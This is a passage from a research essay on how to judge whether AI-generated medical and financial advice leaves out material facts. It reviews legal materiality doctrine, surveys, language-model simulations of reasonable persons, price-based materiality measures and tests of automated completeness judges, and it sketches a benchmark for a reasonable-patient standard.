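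Padfield's 202 survey respondents were law professors at a workshop, law students and business undergraduates. He counted as investors only the 39 students and six professors who had personally decided to buy a particular company's shares or bonds. He admits that he was not a survey expert, that he used people he could easily reach, and that their answers might not match what they would do with their own money. Even with a random sample of 45 investors, a result of 33% would be compatible with a true figure from about 20% to 50%.

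He also did not ask about any plainly trivial statement. Some people may call almost anything important once a survey draws their attention to it, and without such a question nobody can tell how many of the 45 did so. If a third of them would have called the colour of the company's logo important, the 33% for Tellabs would not be evidence that the statement in that case mattered to them. Padfield acknowledges this problem but points out that a researcher who includes a trivial statement as a control must already have decided that it is immaterial, which is what the survey is supposed to find out.

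Padfield interpreted the judges' claim that no reasonable investor could care as a prediction that nobody would say yes to the weakest statement. His statistical test compared that prediction with the 15 people who did say yes, and the difference was far too large to be chance. But a single yes would have been enough to refute the claim if it came from a reasonable investor, so the refutation depends on whether the 45 respondents were reasonable, not on how many said yes. Padfield assumed that anyone who had chosen a share or bond was reasonable.

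The survey is better evidence that investors disagree. If a fact is material when at least half of investors consider it important, three of the five statements were material. With a 30% cut-off all five were, and with an 80% cut-off only the growth forecast was. Padfield noticed that investors who sue might use a result of 30% to persuade a judge to let the case continue, but the company could then tell the jury that 70% of investors did not care.

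He had also planned to ask whether each statement significantly altered the total mix of information, but he dropped the question after trying it on the law professors, who found it confusing. If law professors cannot readily answer a question in Marshall's words, surveys of the public will have to use a simpler one, which may measure something slightly different.

### Measuring choices instead of opinions

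Osovsky (2016), in *Puffery on the Market*, tested whether such statements change what people do. Four groups of about 110 investors read about four companies, based on four federal court cases, and each investor divided an imaginary $10,000 among them. One group read puffery about every company, and another read neutral statements instead. The other two groups read puffery about two of the companies and neutral statements about the rest, so Osovsky could see whether a company attracted more money when it boasted and its rivals did not.

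In most instances puffery made no difference to how people invested, as the courts had assumed. The exception was a set of statements by the chief executive of a company that planned to turn plastic waste into oil, who said that Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and several large firms were interested and that Bill Clinton had agreed to be associated with the company. A court had called these statements puffery, but they sound like facts, and they appeared to affect investment decisions. Experienced investors were less affected than others.

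Padfield and Osovsky seem to disagree because they measured different things. Many people will say that a statement is important and then make the same choice they would have made without it. Marshall's test does not require a fact to change the shareholder's vote, so Padfield's question is closer to the law. For the same reason, Osovsky's finding of no effect does not prove that the statements were immaterial. Averages can also hide real effects. If a boast persuades ten people to invest $500 more and makes ten others suspicious enough to invest $500 less, the average investment stays the same. In both studies, though, the statements that sounded most like facts had the strongest results.

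Both studies concern companies' statements, whereas a completeness requirement concerns an adviser's omissions. Osovsky's method would suit the study of omissions well. In the back-surgery example, researchers could show half the participants an answer that mentions six weeks of recovery and the others the same answer without it, then compare how many choose the operation. They could then ask everyone how important the recovery time was. That would measure influence and stated importance for the same fact, but it would take a new experiment for every fact and every kind of decision.

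### Patients, doctors and the wording of a risk

Doctors may misjudge what patients want to know. Studdert and colleagues cite earlier research, on subjects such as prenatal genetic testing and hormone treatment, which found that patients and doctors often prefer different treatments because they value the outcomes differently and tolerate different amounts of risk. Studdert and colleagues expect a similar gap over disclosure, and they see the difference in win rates as a possible sign of one. The inference is reasonable, but neither the verdicts nor the treatment preferences directly measure which risks patients want to hear about. If the inference is right, a panel of doctors would leave out some facts that patients want, even if its members tried to imagine themselves as patients.

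People's answers also depend on how a survey describes the facts. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Hoffman recounts, participants chose between two programmes for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain result. Another group saw the same choice described in deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first programme, and 78% chose the gamble. Patients also react differently when they hear that 90 out of 100 people are alive five years after an operation than when they hear that ten are dead.

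The score for a fact's importance therefore depends partly on how the fact is worded. If 80% of patients call a risk important when a survey describes it as "one patient in ten dies within five years", a checker could not assume the same score for "90% survival". Researchers could test several wordings and report the range of scores, which would at least show which facts people consider important whatever the wording.

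### Whether more disclosure helps

Hoffman summarises research that partly supports Marshall's warning about an avalanche of trivial information. As people receive more information, their decisions improve up to a point and then get worse. In experiments on choosing a house, people were less likely to pick the one that best suited them once the description covered more than about ten features. Some researchers think people with too much to consider fall back on shortcuts, such as choosing an investment fund by its manager's reputation instead of its holdings.

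Grether, Schwartz and Wilde argued in 1986 that information overload is not a real problem, because people given more information switch to an easier way of deciding. That answers Marshall's concern only if the easier way still leads to good decisions. A patient who reads only the first three of thirty listed risks may decide well if those three are the most serious. If the serious risks are scattered among minor ones such as bruising, the same shortcut could make her miss the risk of paralysis.

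The research suggests that more complete answers can be harder to use well, and that a checker which only penalises omissions would push developers towards such answers. But the house experiments don't justify a limit of ten facts per answer, because comparing the same features across several houses is harder than reading ten facts about one operation. To set a sensible limit for a chatbot, researchers would have to vary the length of its answers and test what users understood and chose.

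### Whether surveys can settle a legal standard

Some lawyers would reply that this research misses the point, because the legal test is what a reasonable person should consider important, and surveys measure only what people do consider important. In a lawsuit against Papa John's, for example, a jury found that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." had deceived a substantial number of customers, or was likely to. The appeals court overturned the verdict because "better" was too vague for anyone to rely on. It did not need to deny that customers had believed the slogan, because it held, in effect, that the law would not protect them if they did.

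Tushnet (2019), in *On Puffery*, thinks courts should admit this. She argues that puffery is supposed to mean claims that consumers ignore, but that courts ignore these claims without requiring or even allowing evidence of how consumers react to them. She would keep the doctrine for claims whose truth is too difficult to judge in court, but wants judges to stop justifying it with guesses about consumers. If she is right, Padfield's 84% might embarrass the judges who wrote those opinions without showing that they should have decided differently.

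Rose's argument also makes court rulings less useful as a standard for checking AI advice. She reports that many scholars think judges use puffery and similar doctrines to dismiss weak lawsuits before companies feel forced to settle. A judge may have good reasons to keep a dispute over the word "better" out of court, but they are unrelated to what a person needs to know before buying shares, so a checker has no reason to copy the ruling.

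Hoffman agrees that the judges are applying an ideal. He found that they treat a reasonable investor as an economically rational one, who ignores optimistic talk and reads every warning. He objects to that ideal because it denies protection to ordinary people who invest in ordinary ways. He would rather have courts use experiments on how people actually decide, or at least be open about the standard they are imposing. Padfield's conclusions depend on a similar view, which he states in a footnote as an assumption that judges should try to match what investors actually do. Someone who rejects that assumption can accept all his figures and still side with the courts.

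Ordinary people seem to use "reasonable" to mean something between the average and the ideal. In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (2018), the legal scholar Kevin Tobia asked people for the average, ideal and reasonable amounts of various things, and the reasonable amount tended to fall between the other two. For example, if people think the average patient spends five minutes reading about an operation and ideally would spend an hour, they might call 20 minutes reasonable. On this account, a survey of what patients care about only partly shows what people would consider reasonable, because their judgment also depends on what they think patients ought to care about.

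Researchers could ask patients whether they consider a risk important and, separately, whether they think a sensible patient should. For many facts, likely including the risk of paralysis, the two answers would probably agree, and a checker could use the result without a settled definition of reasonableness. The answers would differ where people doubt their own reactions, as when a patient admits that she is frightened of anaesthetic mainly because of a film she once saw. A survey can show that many patients share her fear, but someone still has to decide whether an answer that omits the tiny risk behind it is incomplete.

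## Using language models to estimate what a reasonable person would want to know

Researchers can survey patients about whether a particular risk matters to them, but they couldn't run a survey on every fact a chatbot might leave out. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, cites an estimate that a single survey costs the US government $65,000, and proposes asking language models instead. A researcher describes a situation to a model many times and uses its answers in place of ordinary people's. If the simulated answers agreed with real ones, a checker could use them to score any fact for importance in minutes.

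Arbel begins with a lawsuit over a television advertisement that appeared to offer a fighter jet for Pepsi points. The judge dismissed the case because "no reasonable, objective person" would have taken the offer seriously. The advertisement was aimed at teenagers, but she had no practical way to find out what they thought. Judges who rule that no reasonable investor could care about an omitted fact have the same difficulty.

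### Arbel's method

Asking a model directly what a reasonable person would think is unreliable for two reasons. The model was trained on court opinions and textbooks, so it may repeat legal doctrine instead of predicting what people would say. It may also guess what the researcher hopes to find. For example, if the prompt shows two versions of a story side by side, the model can infer that they are supposed to get different answers.

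Arbel ran each test in a fresh session with no memory of the others, so a session that read one version of a story could not adjust its answer to fit another. He randomly assigned sessions to versions, much as a drug trial assigns patients to a drug or a placebo, and compared the average answers. Because he was comparing versions, a model's "6 out of 7" did not have to mean the same as a person's, as long as both ratings rose or fell together when the same detail changed.

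He took three published experiments on human participants and repeated them with eight models, including GPT-5 Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5, collecting nearly 10,000 simulated judgments. He ran each experiment with and without personas. One persona was Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old Hispanic woman with a high school education who owns her home and leans Democrat.

Many runs of a model are weaker evidence than a survey of the same number of people, because repeated runs make the model's average steadier without correcting its errors. If 60% of patients care about a risk and the model's answers imply 90%, the estimate will stay near 90% however many times the model is run.

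In the first experiment, originally run by the legal scholar Christopher Jaeger, participants rated on a 21-point scale how negligent people were for failing to take a precaution before an accident. Ratings were about 5 points higher when participants read that 90% of people take the precaution than when they read that 10% do. The cost of the precaution changed the ratings by only 1.1 points, which could have been chance. The models' ratings changed by 9.7 points for common practice and 4.4 points for cost, so they exaggerated both effects. But the models were not merely repeating legal textbooks, which put more weight on cost than on common practice.

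### The consent experiment

The second experiment is the most relevant to disclosure. It comes from Roseanna Sommers, who studies how ordinary people understand consent. In the experiment, a customer wants reward points for a trip he is planning. He doesn't care what he buys, because he will give the item to charity. In one version, the clerk tells him the item is a bicycle when it is a camera. In the other, the clerk describes the item truthfully but falsely says the purchase will earn points.

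Participants rated how much the lie mattered to the customer and how far he had consented to the purchase, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Arbel gave the same task to models with 202 different personas. The average ratings were:

| | Lie about the item | Lie about the points |
|---|---|---|
| How much it mattered, people | 5.46 | 6.31 |
| How much it mattered, models | 5.00 | 6.41 |
| Consent, people | 3.68 | 4.72 |
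| Consent, models | 2.08 | 2.42 |

People thought the lie about points mattered more, but they also thought the customer consented to a greater degree when told that lie. They seem to have reasoned that he at least agreed to buy the thing he received. The law usually treats a lie about something material as undermining consent, so the models could not have found this pattern by applying doctrine. Seven of the eight models reproduced the pattern. The eighth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed a difference in the opposite direction, but it was small enough to be due to chance.

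Anyone who uses simulated respondents to judge materiality therefore has to choose the question carefully. The legal tests depend on whether a fact was important to the decision, and people and models both ranked the points first when asked about importance. A programmer who asked instead whether the user had really consented would get the opposite ranking. More accurate models would not solve this problem, since real people give the same answers as the models.

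The experiment is also limited as evidence about advice because it concerned lies rather than omissions. Sommers published it in 2020, so its results may have been in the models' training data. Separate sessions do not share information, but each could still draw on that same training data. Arbel acknowledges that he cannot completely rule out such leakage.

### What matters and how much

Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying "what tends to matter" than at estimating how much each factor matters. The difference would matter if, for example, a court treated any consent rating below 4 as a lack of consent. Going by people's ratings, the customer consented when the clerk lied about the points but not when the clerk lied about the item. He consented in neither case according to the models' ratings, even though they put the two lies in the same order.

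A checker has to place each fact above or below the threshold t, so it needs each fact's score as well as its rank. In the back-surgery example, a model could correctly rank the recovery time fourth of the five facts and still put it on the wrong side of a 50% threshold. Rankings would be more useful to a developer who had already limited an answer to, say, six facts and wanted to choose the most important ones.

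Models also tend to give the highest possible rating. When most ratings are at the maximum, readers cannot use them to tell an important fact from a vital one. About 73% of the models' ratings of how much the lie about points mattered were 7 out of 7 without a persona, compared with about 42% with personas.

The third experiment tested whether models answer like ordinary people or like lawyers. This matters for advice because the reasonable-patient test was meant to replace the professional's view with the patient's. Respondents read about a consumer who had been promised no fees but found a $2.99 charge in the fine print. They rated how far he had consented to the charge, how fair it was, and how likely a court was to enforce it. All eight models rated enforcement highest and fairness lowest, but both ordinary people and legally trained respondents had done the same, so the order of the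 ratings does not show which group the models resemble.

The size of the ratings is more informative. By that measure, five of the eight models were closer to ordinary people and three were closer to the legally trained group, a split that could easily be chance. Giving the models personas moved six of them towards ordinary people. These results only weakly support Arbel's description of the models as speaking in a lay register. A developer who used one of the three models closer to the legally trained group might unknowingly get an estimate nearer to the professional standard.

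The choice of persona can also settle a legal dispute without anyone noticing. *Materiality in Focus* (Keener, Harris and colleagues, 2024) describes using ChatGPT and another program to model the reasonable investor. The prompts drew on Warren Buffett's approach to investing and an auditing standard that assumes people study accounts with reasonable diligence. That investor is very different from the one Rose found in the court decisions, an ordinary person with a basic grasp of finance. Two teams could get different verdicts from the same model because they had described different investors to it.

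### People and models on 25 questions

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) compared people and models more broadly. They used 25 questions with numerical answers, such as how many weeks a building project can reasonably run late. Thirteen came from Tobia's study of how people use the word "reasonable". About half of the 500 participants gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the rest gave the amount they considered ideal. The researchers then asked 26 models for the reasonable amount, 20 times per question, without assigning them personas.

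Three statistical tests compared the model and human answers to each question. The first found a significant difference in how widely the answers were spread on 20 of the 25 questions. The second looked for any difference between the two sets of answers as a whole and found one on 23. The third estimated the probability that a randomly chosen model answer would be higher than a randomly chosen human one, where 0.50 means that neither group tends to answer higher. On 19 questions, the model answers tended to be significantly higher or lower than the human ones.

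One question asked what percentage of the available medical details a patient wants to hear from a doctor. The probability that a model's answer was higher than a person's was 0.50, so models did not tend to answer higher or lower than people. But the spread of the answers differed significantly, and so did their overall distribution. Suppose, for example, that half of all patients want 60% of the details, the other half want 100%, and every model answers 80%. A model's answer is then higher than a patient's half the time and lower half the time, so the probability is 0.50 even though no patient wants 80%.

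Even a perfect match on this question would be of limited use to a checker, because the question measures how much information people want in general, whereas a completeness requirement has to identify particular facts. A checker that knows a patient wants 80% of the details, for example, still cannot tell which 20% to leave out.

The models' answers were often much more uniform than people's. When asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs, they almost always answered 24 hours. Patel and colleagues observe that the models treated a standard as if it were a rule. Most models also said a car manufacturer should spend 5% of its profits on extra safety features, and gave $50 as the price of a permit for a demonstration.

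Uniform answers from simulated respondents would seriously distort a checker's scores, because each score is meant to be the share of reasonable people who find a fact important. If 35% of patients care about a six-week recovery but only 3% of simulated respondents say they do, the recovery time looks clearly immaterial, and it would not reach a human reviewer in the design that sends them every fact scoring between 20% and 80%. Uniform answers would therefore hide disagreement about the facts that most need review.

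Widening every spread by the same amount wouldn't correct for this, because the models' answers varied far more than people's on how long the government can detain an immigrant before deportation. The typical distance from the middle answer was 60 days for models and 8 days for people.

### Which people the models resemble

The models also tended to favour the government and companies. These are the median answers to six of the questions:

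| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before deportation | 10 days | 90 days |
| Car maker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |
| Chance that a polluting company pollutes again | 50% | 30% |

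Patel and colleagues write that the models' typical answer was never wildly different from people's, which is hard to reconcile with the gap between 90 days and 10. They did not design the questions to detect this kind of lean, and they treat the pattern as preliminary. Some of the models' answers may just repeat figures that are common in laws and contracts. That would still be a problem for a checker, because what companies usually do is a poor guide to what their investors or customers want to know. If the same lean affected judgments about disclosure, simulated investors would excuse omissions that real investors would not.

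The researchers scored how closely the models' pattern of answers across all 25 questions matched that of different groups of people, with 1 meaning the same pattern. The models were slightly closer to men than to women, and to people aged 45 or over than to younger people. They were also closer to white participants (0.702) than to others (0.686), and to people with a bachelor's degree (0.706) than to those without one (0.687). These differences are statistically significant, but the researchers calculated them from thousands of simulated pairings, so their small size is more informative than their significance. The human groups differed significantly from each other on only three questions.

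A difference that is small on average could still matter for particular facts. If people who do physical work care more about six weeks of recovery than office workers do, simulated respondents that resemble graduates will underrate it. Arbel warns that models favour majority opinion because their training rewards common patterns. That suits a test based on a typical person but may hide concerns that only a minority has. He recommends trying personas from minority groups and also consulting real members of those groups, because models simulate them less reliably.

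### Market reaction as a measure of materiality

Share prices might show what investors consider important without anyone having to ask them. *Streaming Knowledge Compilation* (Huerta, 2026) used prices this way to decide which news a language model should keep in its reference notes. It treated an article about a company as material if, over the next five trading days, the company's share price was more than twice as volatile as the average for the 39 large American companies in the sample. About 7% of 76,130 articles met that definition.

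Huerta used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to predict from each headline whether the article would count as material. The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen material article gets a higher score than a randomly chosen immaterial one. Prompting the model for a probability gave 0.541, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, reached 0.728. The model's internal activity therefore contained relevant information that prompting did not elicit.

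The probe's precision was 0.13, so 87% of the articles it flagged were not material by Huerta's definition. In a typical batch of 1,000 articles, 72 would be material. The probe would find 42 of them, miss 30 and wrongly flag about 280 others. Huerta accepts this because an unnecessary note does little harm and can be removed later. In advice to a patient, that many unnecessary warnings would be the avalanche of trivial information that Marshall feared.

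The definition of materiality is a bigger problem. It depends on the company and the date but not on what the article says, so every article about a company on a given day gets the same label. A profile of the founder counts as material if it appears just before a disastrous earnings report. And because Huerta compared each company with the others, none of the articles about energy companies counted as material in over a year of news, though investors in those companies would surely have considered some of them material.

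American courts are divided on whether a price movement can settle materiality. *In Re Merck & Co. Securities Litigation* (Ambro, 2005) concerned a disclosure by the drug company Merck about how a subsidiary counted its revenue. Merck gave some details in a filing, but its share price fell only after a newspaper article explained what those details implied. According to LexPlug's summary of the case, the article appeared two months after the disclosure, and the court held that the disclosure was immaterial because the price had not fallen straight after it. The court assumed that an efficient market reacts to public information at once. *Immaterial Lies*, a 2010 law review article, lists rules like this among the "safety valves" that limit securities lawsuits.

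The Ninth Circuit, by contrast, held in 2017 that price movements are relevant to whether investors relied on a statement, but not to whether it was material. This fits better with *Basic*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court asked what a reasonable investor would have considered significant. A price can stay the same because two pieces of news cancel out, or because few traders understood a disclosure. It can also fall for reasons unrelated to the missing fact. Shares in Zicam's maker recovered after its press release, although the danger to patients had not changed.

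Canadian law comes closer to using price as the test. *Discovering material information using hierarchical Reformer model on financial regulatory filings* (Mercier and Narsimhan, 2022) quotes a definition under which a change in a company's business is material if it "would reasonably be expected to have a significant effect" on the price or value of its securities. This definition still depends on what someone could reasonably expect beforehand, rather than on what the price later did. Mercier and Narsimhan, who worked for Quebec's financial regulator, trained a model to predict from a company's filings whether trading in its shares would increase the next day. They hoped the sentences the model weighted most heavily would reveal material information, but some of those sentences only named the company or gave standard warnings about forecasts.

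For most advice, no market price shows how much a piece of information matters. Markets don't measure how patients value a 1% risk of paralysis, and no share price will move when a chatbot leaves out the advice to hold shares for at least five years.

### Whether a model can set the standard for other models

Using simulated respondents would give up some of the independence from models that makes the legal tests attractive. Less independence is lost if a person or an independent list supplies the candidate facts, because the simulated respondents then only have to rate them. They may give a high rating to a fact that the chatbot failed to mention.

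But the ratings can have the same gaps as the chatbot's advice. If a model's answers tend to presuppose that users have salaried jobs with paid sick leave, its advice will leave out the recovery time, and respondents simulated with the same model will rate the recovery time as unimportant. Using another developer's model might help, but Patel and colleagues cite evidence that models from different developers give strikingly similar answers, possibly because they were trained on much of the same text.

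Huerta found a related problem when one model both wrote and graded answers. The model answered questions about company news from after its training, either from memory or with notes chosen in hindsight as the most material. Its answers from memory scored higher, averaging 3.97 out of 5, compared with 3.45 for those written with the notes. Huerta attributes this to the grader, which rewarded fluent, confident answers and could not verify the newer facts. The notes did raise scores on questions about Wikipedia edits, but the company results show that a grader can score an answer higher for reasons unrelated to the information in it.

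Arbel would use simulated respondents as "adjuncts, not arbiters". A judge could consult them to test her intuition, provided she disclosed the model, the prompt and the personas so that both sides could try alternatives. He would rely on them most where a legal question turns on what ordinary people understand, and less where it turns on what people ought to do. The reasonable-patient test involves both kinds of question.

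A standard based on a model would also change whenever the developer updated the model. An answer that passed before an update could fail after it, even if patients still wanted the same information. Freezing one version would prevent this, but the frozen model would gradually fall behind public opinion, a problem Arbel calls "democratic lag".

Both main studies used models from 2024 and 2025. Developers have since released far more capable ones, so the exact scores and leanings are out of date. Newer models may estimate the size of effects better, but their answers may remain uniform if the uniformity comes from shared training data. Greater capability would not by itself make a model's answers as varied as a population's. Newer models are also more likely to have been trained on the human studies, and perhaps on Arbel's paper, which makes it harder to tell prediction from memorization.

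Neither study included a question about a fact missing from advice, so the most useful experiment has yet to be done. Researchers could take real chatbot answers, have independent experts list what each one omits, and ask both patients and simulated respondents how important each omission is. They would need to collect the patients' ratings before publishing anything that a model could learn from.

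A developer could run a smaller version of this test before relying on simulated scores. Suppose simulated respondents rate 1,000 candidate facts, and 100 score between 20% and 80%. The developer could survey people about those 100, plus a random 50 of the other 900. If people put 10 of the 50 on the other side of the threshold, about 180 of the 900 are probably misclassified, and the developer should not use the scores without a larger survey. If people match the simulated result on all 50, the developer has some reason to trust the rest, at least for similar questions and that version of the model.

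## Tests of automated completeness judges

A checker with an accurate importance score for every fact would still have to detect which facts an answer leaves out. Developers often use an LLM judge for this instead of clinicians, who are slow and expensive. DeLucia and colleagues tested LLM judges on 1,821 answers to medical questions by comparing the judges' completeness verdicts with verdicts based on clinicians' work.

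### Judges and clinicians compared

The answers came from two collections. For the first, MedExpert, clinicians wrote 108 questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, and five language models answered each one. Clinicians then listed what each of the 540 answers left out and rated how much harm each omission could cause. DeLucia and colleagues counted an answer as incomplete if it had an omission rated worse than mild, and 34% of the answers did.

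The other 1,281 answers came from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, for which clinicians wrote separate criteria for each question. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marked whether each answer met each criterion, and an answer counted as complete if it met at least 75% of its criteria. By that measure, 77% of the answers were incomplete, even though HealthBench supplies them as ideal answers.

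Each judge combined one of three models with one of three rubrics. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini, and OpenBioLLM-70B, which has extra training on biomedical text. The simplest rubric was a three-point scale for whether the answer omitted anything clinically significant. Another was a five-point scale for how much harm an omission could cause. The third was a checklist specific to each question, scored by the share of items the answer covered.

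The main measure was AUC, the same statistic as Huerta's AUROC. It is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, so guessing gets 0.5. Excluding one flawed condition, the judges got 0.49 to 0.56 on MedExpert and 0.50 to 0.66 on HealthBench. GPT-5 Mini did best, with the five-point scale, and the extra biomedical training did not help.

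Judges this weak would be little help to a hospital in choosing which answers clinicians should review. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to review 90% to 92% of all the answers, and they could have caught about as many by reviewing 90% at random.

DeLucia and colleagues also gave some judges worked examples and told them to search actively for missing information. With the three-point scale, Llama then caught 47% of the incomplete HealthBench answers, up from 4%. DeLucia and colleagues attribute such gains to judges flagging more answers, not to judges getting better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. That is mostly right, although Llama's AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63 while GPT-5 Mini's fell from 0.64 to 0.58. The clearest example of indiscriminate flagging is GPT-5 Mini with a checklist. It must have flagged nearly every answer in MedExpert,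 because it caught all the incomplete ones but only 34% of the answers it flagged were incomplete, the same share as in the whole collection.

DeLucia and colleagues excluded the flawed condition from their conclusions. In that condition, judges used the clinicians' own checklists on HealthBench and got an AUC of 0.85 to 0.93, but GPT-4.1 had produced the "correct" verdicts by marking the same answers against the same checklists. The test therefore measured whether two models agreed about which items an answer contained.

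The excluded result still suggests that models can check an answer against a list written by someone else. On MedExpert, where the judges had to write their own checklists, the AUC was only 0.50 to 0.51. The two collections differ in other ways, but the contrast favours giving the checker a fixed list over having it generate one for each question.

### Reasons for the verdicts

A judge can also flag an incomplete answer for the wrong reason. DeLucia and colleagues pooled 8,725 cases in which a judge and the clinicians both found an answer incomplete, and had GPT-5 Mini compare their reasons. The judge had identified the clinicians' main concern in only 24.6% of these cases. In 45.2% the reasons partly overlapped, and in 30.2% they were entirely different. This scoring was lenient, because a judge got full credit for naming the clinicians' concern no matter how many others it added. GPT-5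 Mini was also one of the judges in the study, which makes the exact percentages less certain.

In another 3,440 cases, a judge flagged an answer that the clinicians had accepted. Depending on the rubric, 50% to 81% of these flags concerned something the clinicians considered non-essential. In other cases, judges flagged answers for lacking the level of detail a doctor would need, or for lacking emergency warnings when the question was minor.

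In 8,759 cases, judges passed an answer that the clinicians had found incomplete. In 49% to 77% of these cases, the judge's explanation showed no awareness of the missing fact. The worked examples reduced this share from 77% to 50% for the three-point scale, but judges then more often mentioned the omission and rated it unimportant. Detecting more omissions is of little use in a materiality test if the judge then misjudges their importance. DeLucia and colleagues also describe judges accepting a generic referral to a doctor as if it covered the missing information.

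### Later judges and omission detectors

The models in that study are now old, but a test published in August 2026 found a similar weakness. Fox and colleagues took notes of medical consultations and made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. They gave LLM judges the transcript and checked whether each flawed note scored lower than the original, counting a tie as half right. Eight judge designs got 79% to 94% of the pairs right when a fact was added or altered, but only 50% to 63% when one was removed.

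The judge performed better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A system that did this in separate steps flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the intact ones. A single prompt with similar instructions flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, so it still missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with omissions. The same prompt was much less effective when the judge could not reason before answering, so tests without reasoning probably understate what current models can do.

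Advice is harder to check than a clinical note because there is no transcript to compare it with. A program can extract "allergic to clindamycin" from a consultation and then look for it in the note, but no document contains every fact that a person considering back surgery should hear. Human review is not a reliable fallback. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions researchers had planted.

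Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, describe an omission detector that works without a transcript. They give a model a medical question and an answer, and prompt it to find "the smallest omission" that could cause even a very low level of harm. The model explains each omission and rates its own confidence and the level of harm. The prompt is close to the "might" test that the U.S. Supreme Court rejected in *TSC*, because almost any missing detail could do slight harm to someone. A developer could keep only the omissions with a high harm rating, but Liu and colleagues had no clinicians' verdicts to test those ratings against.

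In a second version, another model criticises the list until it approves. The published instructions direct this critic to check each item's explanation and harm rating, but not to look for omissions that the first model missed.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, July 2026) uses more capable judges. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and gave the rest to four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A good answer would acknowledge that information was missing, express suitable uncertainty or ask a question. The study is relevant to a test modelled on *Montgomery*, under which an adviser may be at fault for failing to ask, but it does not examine whether a judge can find facts missing from an answer.

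The same four models then judged all 200 answers, and two independent clinicians rated a sample of 50. The judges accepted between 66% and 84% of that sample, while one clinician accepted 52% and the other 70%. All four judges were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other. Even when all four judges accepted an answer, the stricter clinician sometimes rejected it (8 of 31 answers).

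Afrasyab also found that a model's standing could depend on the judge. GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own answers overconfident, but the figure was 30% according to the other three judges. Some of the disagreement between judges and clinicians may come from the test itself. Of the 33 different shortened messages in the sample, 24 broke off mid-word and 14 still contained enough information for a proper answer.

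### Financial benchmarks

Benchmarks for financial AI mostly have other aims. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) has a judge compare answers about financial regulation with a standard answer and list any missed obligations, such as the duty to identify customers under money-laundering rules. The judge also lists anything beyond the standard answer as an "unnecessary extension". If the standard answer omitted a material fact, a model that supplied it might appear to have padded its answer.

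*ShiJianBench* (2026) evaluates AI investment advisers over long conversations. Its compliance score penalises invented facts and promises of guaranteed returns, and its accuracy score measures whether the advice fits the user's circumstances. An adviser that ignored the saver's two-year deadline could lose marks for accuracy, but neither score directly measures whether the advice left out a material fact.

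*FinAutoRubric* (2026), which describes a program that writes grading criteria for financial research, offers more encouraging evidence about generated lists. Analysts compared the program's criteria with an expert's for 45 queries without knowing which were which, and a majority preferred the expert's for only five. However, the analysts were choosing a tool for grading research, not deciding what an ordinary investor needs to hear, and they could have overlooked the same facts as the program. Testing judges of financial advice with DeLucia and colleagues' method would require real advice in which people had marked the material omissions, and none of these three benchmarks is designed to provide that.

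### Clinicians' rubrics as a professional standard

The medical benchmarks treat clinicians' judgment as the correct answer. In MedExpert, for example, clinicians decided which missing facts could harm a patient. This resembles the professional standard for informed consent, under which doctors also decide what the patient needs to hear. But that standard is based on what doctors usually say, whereas the clinicians assessed what an answer ought to contain.

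In *Montgomery*, responsible doctors supported the obstetrician's decision not to tell the patient about the risk of shoulder dystocia. If those doctors had annotated a benchmark, they would probably have labelled an answer complete even if it omitted that risk. An automated judge that flagged the omission would then have lost marks for over-flagging, although the UK Supreme Court held that the patient should have been told.

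Patients may likewise want to know some of the omitted facts that the clinicians in DeLucia and colleagues' study considered non-essential, but the study has no patient ratings of those facts to test this. Potential harm is also too narrow a criterion for the reasonable-patient test. A patient who learns only after surgery that recovery takes six weeks may lose income without suffering any medical harm, but she could reasonably have considered the recovery time before agreeing to the operation.

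A judge could therefore agree with the clinicians on every answer and still approve answers that fail the reasonable-patient test. High agreement would be better evidence that the judge could apply something like the professional standard than that it could apply the reasonable-patient test.

### A benchmark for the reasonable-patient test

A benchmark for the patient test would have to start from decisions, with each case describing a patient, the choice she faces and what she already knows. Clinicians would list the risks and alternatives. People who had already had the treatment could add facts that clinicians tend to overlook, such as how long they struggled to climb stairs. The clinicians would then check every fact on the combined list.

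A different group of people would rate the facts. They should be people who could plausibly face the decision but do not know how it turned out for the patient. They would read an answer and say whether they would seriously weigh each missing fact in deciding. Including a few trivial facts, such as the price of parking, would help identify raters who call everything important. Researchers could also test several wordings of each risk.

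With 100 people rating each fact, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. If 55% of them call a fact important, the share in the wider population could be above or below a 50% threshold. The benchmark should label such facts as contestable instead of classifying them as important or unimportant. At 100 ratings per fact, fifty decisions with ten candidate facts each would need 50,000 ratings, or 2,500 people rating 20 facts each.

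Researchers could then use Fox and colleagues' method to create the test answers, removing a material fact from one copy of a good answer and an immaterial fact from another. A judge would have to flag the first copy, name the missing fact and accept the second. People would also need to rate the remaining omissions again after each change. In the back-surgery example, removing the exercise programme from the answer makes the recovery time less important.

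Some cases would need a whole conversation to test whether the chatbot had learned what mattered to the particular patient. If a simulated patient mentioned early on that she sings in a choir, the judge would have to flag an answer about neck surgery that left out the risk of hoarseness. Another patient might reveal that she has diabetes only if asked, and the judge would have to flag the chatbot's failure to ask about her health.

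### Disclaimers and referrals

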